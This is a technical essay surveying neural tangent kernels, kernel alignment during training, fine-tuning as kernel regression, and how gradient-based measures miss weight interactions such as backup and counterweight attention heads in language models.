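Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the kernel enters a slower phase after a few epochs. They took the kernel at different points in training, fitted each one to all 64,000 training images, and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the initial kernel tracked the network well. After that, the error fell along a roughly straight line until the network had nearly fitted its training data, at 32 epochs.

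They regard their results as compatible with the earlier measurements, and the disagreement comes largely from the scale of the plot. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from epoch 1 to epoch 2 is the same as the distance from 16 to 32. A kernel that improves by the same factor each time the training time doubles therefore improves less and less per epoch. This slowdown does not mean that the kernel has finished learning after three epochs.

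Some theories allow the kernel to change but assume that its higher-order analogues, built from second and later derivatives, stay constant. Vyas and colleagues found that these also change significantly. For such networks, adding one more term to the expansion around the initial weights doesn't solve the problem.

### The kernel turns towards the task

The kernel's changes are what matter for interpretability. Researchers measure them with alignment, which Lim and colleagues used to measure how closely shortcut labels line up with the leading eigenvectors.

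The four-weight network shows the effect if it starts with all its weights at 0.1 and learns to output 1 on input a and 0 on input b. Its kernel starts at 0.02 for each input and 0 between them, and its alignment with the targets is 0.71. Training raises w1 and w2 to 1, while v1 and v2 shrink from 0.1. The kernel value is then 2 for a and below 0.02 for b, and the alignment is almost exactly 1. The leading weight direction now involves only w1 and w2.

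But the normalised couplings are 1 within each path and 0 between the paths, both before and after training. Normalising removes differences in size, so in this network the clustering procedure discards every change that training made to G.

Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, measured alignment with the labels in larger networks, after subtracting the average gradient. In VGG19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this alignment rose during training. The largest and average eigenvalues grew by more than a factor of 100, and the largest grew fastest.

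They also tracked the effective rank, a smoothed count of the eigenvalues that matter:

```
effective rank = exp( − Σ_j μ_j · ln μ_j )       μ_j = λ_j / Σ_k λ_k
```

The effective rank is 2 for two equal eigenvalues and 1.9 for eigenvalues of 5 and 10. Early in training, the kernel's effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, and the top 40 of its 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up over 70% of the total.

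Kernel alignment reflects more than the labels in the training set. Baratin and colleagues trained a network with many of the training labels randomised. While test accuracy was rising, alignment was much higher on correctly labelled test images than on the training images. The kernel's effective rank fell during this period, then rose again when the network began to memorise the wrong labels. In another experiment, they mixed 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits with 1,000 difficult examples, and alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary ones.

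This is why a trained network's kernel can be informative where the initial one isn't. It also makes it harder to find many groups of weights. If the kernel aligned perfectly with a single list of labels, all the centred gradients would be parallel. The centred version of G would then have rank one and merge all the active weights into one group, as a context with a single gradient does. Real kernels fall well short of this limit, and their small eigenvalues don't vanish. Still, the more strongly a kernel aligns with the labels, the more any finer grouping of the weights is confined to its small eigenvalues, where noise is a bigger problem.

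The kernel's change during training doesn't always help the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training raised the kernel's alignment with the function being learned much more than with any other eigenvector of the initial kernel. They then trained ResNet18 on the 400th eigenvector and compared it with two linearised models, one using its initial kernel and one using its final kernel. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel but was far less accurate on new images, about as inaccurate as ResNet18 itself. High alignment with the training labels can therefore be a sign of overfitting.

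### Why it turns, and when the final kernel is enough

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out the mechanism for a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, f(x) = aᵀWx. Its kernel is

```
K(x, x′) = xᵀ WᵀW x′ + ‖a‖² · x·x′
```

The second term treats all directions of the input alike, but the first can come to favour some of them. Suppose the target is s·β·x, where β is a direction of length one and s is the strength of the signal. When the starting weights are tiny, so are the outputs, and the errors are nearly equal to the targets. If the inputs are also whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, training early on follows

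```
da/dt ≈ s · W β
dW/dt ≈ s · a βᵀ
```

Each layer's growth speeds up the other's, so both grow exponentially, and W grows only along β. WᵀW becomes dominated by ββᵀ, so the kernel gives more weight to the direction the task depends on. The loss hardly changes during this period because the output is a product of two quantities that are still small. Alignment takes time of order 1/s, but the loss begins to fall only at about (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment.

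Afterwards the kernel grows without changing direction. This has the same effect as keeping the kernel fixed and raising the learning rate, so training reaches the same solution sooner. Apart from an error that shrinks as the starting weights get smaller, the network therefore ends up at the kernel regression solution for its *final* kernel, which differs from the solution for its initial kernel.

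Their experiments with nonlinear networks gave consistent results. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Its kernel had aligned by time 50, well before the loss began to change at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, predicted the network's outputs on test images well.

Whitening is a strong condition because natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. Without it, the kernel keeps changing direction while the loss falls, and the trained network departs from the regression solution. Small starting weights also matter for the argument. The theory explains how a network can learn features and still match its final kernel, but it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary trained network will.

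### How closely does a final kernel track the network?

For the network that tells dogs from horses, Vyas and colleagues took a kernel after training on n images and fitted it to the same n images. The kernel was about as accurate as the network across dataset sizes, but only because each size had its own kernel. When they fitted a single kernel to varying amounts of data, β was 0.103 for the kernel taken after training on 16,000 images and 0.097 for the one taken after 64,000, both well below the network's 0.307. But the kernel from 64,000 images made fewer errors than the one from 16,000, so the network's features were still improving as the data grew.

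Two classifiers that are each right 93% of the time could be wrong about entirely different images, so equal accuracy doesn't mean equal outputs. The same caution applies to Kaplan and colleagues' study of superconductors, where the trained kernel and the network had similar errors, because those errors come from comparing each model with the measured temperatures, not with each other.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared outputs directly. They used a kernel that adds up the similarities for each class and divides by the sizes of the gradients:

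```
k(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x)·g_c(x′)  /  √( Σ_c ‖g_c(x)‖² · Σ_c ‖g_c(x′)‖² )
```

where g_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c. They then trained a linear classifier on these similarities, with the same training labels the network had used. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, compares how the two models rank test inputs by the probability they give to the correct class. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

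Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. If ties are ignored, the two models put between 85% and 94% of input pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table gives results for other kernels on two of the networks, the image classifier ResNet18 and the language model BERT-base.

| Kernel | ResNet18: accuracy minus the network's | ResNet18: τ | BERT-base: τ |
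|---|---|---|---|
| Class by class, as above | −0.30 points | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| The same, with randomly projected gradients | −0.20 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Summed outputs, with randomly projected gradients | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Activations of several layers | −0.32 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Activations of the last layer | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

All five kernels come within about a third of a percentage point of ResNet18's accuracy, but their agreement with its outputs varies from 0.41 to 0.78, so accuracy is a poor test of whether a kernel reproduces a network. Summing the outputs saves a lot of memory but loses much of the agreement on ResNet18. A kernel built from the activations of several layers agrees with ResNet18 nearly as well as one built from gradients.

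A τ of 0.78 is hard to judge without a baseline. The classifier learns from the labels rather than from the network's outputs, and the same images are often difficult for two competent models. A second network trained from another random seed would show how much agreement to expect from this shared difficulty alone.

Agreement was lower in a test with sabotaged data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave them all the same false label, so the network learned to produce that label for images with the square. The value of τ was 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on images with the square.

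Yet the same kernel was excellent at detecting the sabotage. The detection rule flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the yellow square. This caught every altered image, with almost no false alarms. Using the last layer's activations instead gave a precision under 2%, so the gradients contained information about the trigger that those activations lacked. A kernel can therefore be useful for finding one thing a network has learned even when it is a mediocre substitute for the whole network. An untrained network would still be worth testing on the same task, since it might also detect the square from the pixels.

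### When fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little more, usually on a narrower task. The kernel at the pretrained weights is both the final kernel of the original training and the initial kernel of the fine-tuning. If the network's errors on the new task are already small, the weights needn't move far, and the remainder of the linear approximation should stay small.

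Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. In most experiments they phrased the task as filling in a blank. For example, they added "This is ___" to a review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

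The table gives average test accuracies for 64 examples per label, with plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Whether one text implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

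Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if the kernel reaches 90% of the fine-tuned model's score, and they report that the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks. Based on the average scores in the setting shown here, it solved 11.

Similar accuracy doesn't establish that fine-tuning *is* kernel regression, so Malladi and colleagues also checked two further conditions. The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel also had to stay roughly the same, with an average relative change below 2. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all the conditions. The limits were chosen by hand and are generous, since a linearised model could miss half of the improvement and still pass, as could a kernel that changed by more than its original size. The result is best read as a rough sorting of the tasks.

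AG News shows why the extra conditions matter. On this task, the kernel was almost as accurate as the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning with the optimiser Adam didn't meet the conditions. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task in the kernel regime, but the rate that gave the best accuracy took the model out of it.

The wording of the task made a large difference. When they attached a new classifier to the model instead of having it fill in a blank, the gap between kernel and fine-tuning reached 16 points on tasks where it was only 3 points with the blank. The prompt for TREC, where the kernel did badly, was just a colon, which gives little indication of what belongs in the blank. They explain this by assuming that a wider pretrained model fills in the blank better, and that its error vanishes in the limit of infinite width. Fine-tuning then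 has less to correct as width grows, and they prove that it becomes kernel regression. The argument resembles the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, in which training is lazy when the outputs start close enough to their targets.

Adam needs a different kernel. Early in training it moves each weight by roughly the same amount, whatever the size of the slope, so Malladi and colleagues replace one of the two gradients by its signs:

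```
K_Adam(x, x′) = J(x) · sign( J(x′) )
```

This kernel isn't symmetric, so it doesn't correspond to G the way JJᵀ does. For networks trained with Adam, the usual K still describes their slopes correctly, but it doesn't govern their training. Malladi and colleagues also mention concurrent work which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

They also prove a theorem about LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains two small added matrices for each weight matrix. With plain gradient descent and large enough added matrices, the kernel for LoRA is close to the kernel for full fine-tuning with high probability. The two methods train entirely different weights, and their coupling matrices have different sizes. Because completely different sets of weights can have nearly identical kernels, a kernel's success at predicting fine-tuning can't show which weights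 function together.

These experiments cover short training runs on small classification tasks. Teaching a model a new skill with a lot of data, or with reinforcement learning, is likely to move the weights much further. Agreement on sentiment labels gives little reason to expect kernel behaviour in those cases.

### A local summary of a long process

One way to read all this is that the kernel is a good summary of how a network behaves near its current weights. It predicts small updates, often predicts short fine-tuning runs, and identifies training examples that resemble a test input. The other reading is that the interesting part of deep learning is the change in the kernel, which any single kernel leaves out. For continuous training with the squared loss, an exact formula shows how the two fit together:

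```
f_final(x) = f₀(x) + η ∫ K_t(x, X) · ( y − f_t(X) ) dt
```

The integral runs over all of training and weights the kernel K_t at each moment by the errors that remain. These errors are close to zero when training ends, so the final kernel contributes almost nothing to the learned function. It is a good guide to that function only if it resembles the kernels from the period when the errors were falling. In silent alignment it does, because the kernel settles before the loss falls.

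The formula can be used to argue that every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel method, and Domingos proved a result of this kind in 2020, with a kernel averaged along the path of training. However, as Atanasov and colleagues point out, the weight given to each training example then depends on the input being tested. Ordinary kernel regression is easy to analyse because those weights are the same for every test input.

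The local reading is more relevant to finding groups of weights, because the question is how the finished network works, not how it got there. But the experiments above compare only accuracies, outputs and whole kernels. They don't alter the weights that an eigenvector or a block picks out, so they don't test the claim about mechanism any further than Lin's experiments did.

The formula suggests an easy check. A researcher who finds a group of weights or a meaningful eigenvector in the final kernel could look for it in copies of the network saved while the loss was falling. If it was already there, it could have shaped what the network learned. Lin's modular addition network passes a version of this test, because the eigenvectors for sums and differences began to form before accuracy jumped. A structure that appears only after the errors are gone would need another explanation, such as the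 weights continuing to drift along directions that don't affect the training outputs.

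## Which dependencies between weights do first derivatives miss?

The most direct way to find out whether two weights interact is to change each one alone, then both, and compare:

```
interaction(p, q)  =  effect(p and q)  −  effect(p)  −  effect(q)
```

If the interaction is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. The change is usually ablation, or removal, which for a weight means setting it to zero. The effect is how far the output drops.

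Coupling in G can't measure interactions between weights, because to first order the effects of several changes on an output always add up, which makes every interaction zero. A nonzero coupling doesn't imply an interaction either. In the four-weight network, w1 and v1 couple on input c = (1, 1), but removing them lowers the output by 2 and 3 separately and by 5 together, so their effects add.

### Three pairs of weights

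Weights can also interact in ways that G represents incorrectly or misses entirely. The table shows three cases, all with x = 1. Each effect is the drop in output after a removal or the rise in output after an increase.

| Network and weights | Change | First alone | Second alone | Both | First-order estimate for both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1·w2·x, with 2 and 1 | Remove | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
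| w1·w2·x, with 0 and 0 | Raise by 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(u, v)·x, with 3 and 2 | Remove | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first-order estimate of the effect of removing a weight is the weight's slope times its value. In the first network, this gives 1 × 2 for w1 and 2 × 1 for w2. Both estimates are exact because the output is linear in each weight while the other stays fixed, but adding them to estimate the effect of removing both weights counts the same path twice.

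The normalised coupling between w1 and w2 is 1, which correctly suggests that they are related, but it doesn't determine what happens when both are removed. A network that computes (w1 + 2·w2)·x has the same slopes at these weights, and therefore the same G. In that network, removing both weights does lower the output by 4.

When both weights are zero, the slope for each is also zero, so G contains only zeros. Gradient descent never moves from a point where every slope is zero, so it can't reveal the effect of raising both weights.

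In the third network, v is a backup. Only the larger weight affects the output, so v has no slope while u is 3. The first-order estimate for removing u is 3, but the output drops by only 1, because v takes over. Once u is gone, v's slope rises from 0 to 1. (The estimate for removing both is right only because the maximum scales in proportion to its two weights.)

More data can show that v matters without showing that it backs up u. Suppose the network computes max(u·x1, v·x2) on the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1). The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each weight has a nonzero slope on only one input, so their coupling is zero, but their interaction on (1, 1) is still 2.

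### What second derivatives add

For a smooth network, the interaction between two removals has an exact formula:

```
interaction(p, q)  =  −θ_p · θ_q · average of ∂²f / ∂θ_p ∂θ_q
```

The average covers every combination of values the two weights can take between their current settings and zero. For the product, the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is −2 × 1 × 1 = −2.

Second derivatives at the current weights don't reveal the backup, because they are all zero at u = 3 and v = 2. All the curvature is on the line u = v, where the two weights switch which one is larger, and removing u crosses that line. Finding this dependence requires evaluating the network at weights other than its current ones.

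The loss Hessian can also almost entirely miss strong interactions between weights when a network fits its data well, because its residual term goes to zero as the errors do. Suppose the product network fits a target of 2 perfectly. The quadratic approximation built from the Hessian correctly predicts that removing either weight will raise the squared loss from 0 to 2. But it predicts that removing both will raise the loss to 8, when the true loss is still 2.

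Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, measured how much of the Hessian the Gauss-Newton part leaves out between pairs of layers. Their corrected version withdraws an earlier claim to a new general calculus, so its main interest here is the measurements. For layers v and w they define

```
gap(v, w)  =  ‖remainder‖ / ‖Gauss-Newton part‖
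```

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A gap of 0.2 means that the remainder is a fifth as large as the Gauss-Newton part.

| Network | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |
| ReLU layers with layer normalisation | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| GELU layers with layer normalisation | 2.30 | 0.52 |
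| One attention head, queries and keys | 57.5 | 69.3 |

The first three networks have six layers and classify CIFAR-10 images. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The attention model's large remainder is unsurprising because the model multiplies queries by keys. But it has only 785 weights and still made sizeable errors after training, which increase the remainder, so 69 may not be typical of attention in language models.

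These gaps concern changes to the layers' activations, not their weights. In the product network, the hidden signal is w1·x and the output is w2 times that signal. Each layer is linear in the signal it receives, so the gap is zero, but the mixed second derivative with respect to w1 and w2 is 1. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh point out that the Hessian for the weights can retain such terms even when the remainder for the activations is zero. A ReLU network with no gap can therefore have many interacting weights.

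### Backups in language models

Language models seem to contain something like the backup weight. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which is surprising because dropout trains a model to work with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of text and found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

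The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the output.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

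Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone. Likewise, v has the same slope as a weight connected to nothing. The real backups already contribute something in the intact model, which should make them easier to find, but the best gradient-based score on that model picked them out with an AUROC of only 0.665, where chance is 0.5. Scoring each head by how much the effect of removing it grew once the name movers were gone raised the AUROC to 0.941. On several other mechanisms, though, the average rank correlation between this score and measured repair was only 0.12.

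A second removal can also do less damage than expected, or even help. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' activations with those from a prompt in which no name is repeated. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the right name's margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads' activations lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's activations had already been replaced.

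They also found that some of the eight heads labelled as backups don't act as backups for the name movers. Earlier researchers had said that four of the eight behave like name movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another of the eight fits the label better, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent.

### Is the repair a reaction?

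Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components thought to react to the damage were already opposing the removed component, and that removing it merely ends the opposition. An ordinary ablation can't settle this because it tests only one level of the signal, at which a component that switches on past a threshold looks the same as one that responds in proportion.

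Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that account for just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They set the true-or-false signal in these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict:

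```
contribution(λ)  =  own + γ·λ
```

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81. It was negative for 52 of them, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses reasonably well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

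If this account is right, much apparent self-repair is a smaller problem for gradients than a dormant backup would be. Suppose a signal u reaches the output directly, while a second path subtracts k times the same signal:

```
f = u − k·u        u = 2,  k = 0.5
```

Removing u lowers the output by 1. This would look like repair to someone who considered only the direct path, because they would expect a drop of 2. The gradient gives the correct drop because it includes both paths. The slope with respect to u is 1 − k = 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The counterweight also shows up in G, since the slope with respect to k is −2.

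The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task, measured at one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In models with two key neurons, small changes to both neurons moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects.

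*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms exist. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it, as counterweights would. The backup heads' response also grew. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce that response, so losing an opposing signal on this direct path can't explain it.

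### Predicting a removal from gradients

The first-order estimate works best for a single weight that has no backup. It is less reliable for groups, which are exactly what a researcher would want to remove after finding blocks in G. Computing the gradients a second time can correct much of the error:

```
interaction(p, q)  ≈  θ_q · (slope of q after removing p  −  slope of q before)
```

In the product network, removing w1 lowers the slope of w2 from 2 to 0, so the estimate is −2. In the backup network, removing u raises the slope of v from 0 to 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. Both estimates are exact. For the two weights at zero, the same calculation works if the researcher raises one weight instead of removing it. One extra gradient computation estimates how p interacts with every other weight in the network, and p can be a group of weights.

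Gong and colleagues computed a gradient-based score for each attention head before and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by the difference. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.938, almost the same as with actual removals. Gradients taken only after the removal gave 0.767. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from computing gradients in only one state of the network, and G has the same weakness.

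A researcher using this method still has to choose what to remove first. Blocks in G are reasonable candidates, and the researcher could remove each one in turn and recompute G for the remaining weights. Weights whose slopes grow may be backups for the removed block, and weights whose slopes vanish probably depended on it.

The *Fruit of Preterition* notes propose using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a joint effect. For two weights, each receives its own effect plus half the interaction. In the backup network, u receives 2 and v receives 1, although the first derivative with respect to v is zero. A network with P weights has 2^P possible groups, so the notes propose considering only the groups produced by a hierarchical clustering.

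Nothing in G would lead a clustering based on it to put u and v together. The notes also suggest measuring a group's effect by the gradient signal or the decrease in loss, but to first order, a group's decrease is the sum of its members' decreases, so no group would ever achieve more than its members do separately. To find groups that do, researchers would have to measure the loss after actually changing the weights.

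The size of the change affects how much these interactions distort a prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads in two ways that would agree if heads didn't interact with the rest of the model. The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the two prompts differed by one word, but 0.51 on the name task with the more different prompts, and 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium. They found essentially no such interactions in 99 of 129 small benchmark transformers compiled from programs, so a method could do well on networks like these and still fail on a trained one.

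### When random directions work as well

Gradients can also identify directions that a network doesn't need. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and looked for the weight directions in which features form. Xu collected the loss gradients for the attention weights from the latest 20 checkpoints and kept their three leading singular directions.

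Xu measured features by the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input. Moving the weights along the three directions produced a change in these slopes whose squared size was more than 100 times that from moving along random directions. Xu warns that a large ratio is almost guaranteed, because the gradients and the feature measure are built from the same derivatives.

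The stronger test controlled which gradients the attention weights received during training. The table gives the number of steps before the network grokked modular addition, averaged over three runs.

| Gradient passed to the attention weights | Steps |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3,358 |
| All except the three diagnosed directions | 3,300 |
| Only the three diagnosed directions | 1,525 |
| All except three random directions | 3,358 |
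| Only three random directions | 1,425 |

Removing the diagnosed directions made almost no difference. Keeping random directions sped up learning at least as much as keeping the diagnosed ones, so the third row is not good evidence that Xu found the directions responsible for learning.

Xu concludes that the speed-up depends on the number of directions, not on which ones they are, but even the number may not be the cause. In another version of the experiment, Xu restricted the optimiser's finished update instead of the gradient, and random directions again more than doubled the speed. The model has 131,072 attention weights, and projecting a vector of that size onto a random three-dimensional subspace keeps on average only about 0.5% of its length. Unless Xu scaled the update back up, the attention weights must have hardly moved. The network may have learned faster because its attention was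 nearly frozen while its other weights trained normally. A run with attention completely frozen would test this.

Removing the diagnosed directions appeared to speed up learning by 21% when Xu restricted the finished update, but the effect disappeared when Xu restricted the gradient instead. The speedup therefore probably came from the way the intervention interfered with the optimiser.

### Testing a block by removing it

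The removal test for a block needs two comparisons, one with other groups of weights and one with other functions. In the four-weight network, let one function be the response to input a and the other the response to input b:

| Weights removed | Drop on a | Drop on b |
|---|---|---|
| w1 and w2 (a block) | 2 | 0 |
| w1 and v1 (one weight from each block) | 2 | 3 |
| w1 alone | 2 | 0 |

The first two removals do equal damage on a, so only the output on b distinguishes the block from an arbitrary pair. In a real network, the researcher should choose the functions before seeing any results, and test on different data from those used to find the block. A simple score is

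```
selectivity = damage to the target function − average damage to the other functions
```

with each function's damage expressed as a share of its original performance.

The researcher then computes the same score for many random groups of weights, which should match the block in size, layers and overall effect on the outputs. If the block scores higher than all of 999 matched groups, the probability of this happening by chance is one in a thousand.

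Gong and colleagues used a demanding version of this control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and total change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups. The AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The original result therefore depended on which heads were removed, not only on how much damage their removal caused.

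Testing a group's effect on other functions can show that it is less specific than it looks. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a test. Removing the components found for some facts about countries usually left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%, but removing those found for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as little as 62–73%.

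If removing a block does no damage, the block might be irrelevant or have a backup. Recomputing the gradients after the removal can suggest where the backup is, and holding the suspected backup's outputs fixed can confirm it. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then fixed the outputs of the eight heads their method had chosen at their original values so that those heads couldn't compensate. This removed another 0.90 of the margin, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. Removing a block gradually, by scaling its weights down in steps, would also help distinguish a proportional counterweight from a backup that takes over at a threshold.

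Passing the test doesn't show that every weight in the block belongs there. Removing w1 alone has the same effect as removing w1 and w2, so the block would also have passed with any idle weight in place of w2. To check whether the weights belong together, the researcher can split the block in two and measure the interaction between the halves. On input a, the interaction between w1 and w2 is −2, because each is useless without the other. An idle weight would have an interaction of zero with w1, and a backup would have a positive one. If the halves of a larger block don't interact on any input, they may be two independent mechanisms that affect the same outputs.
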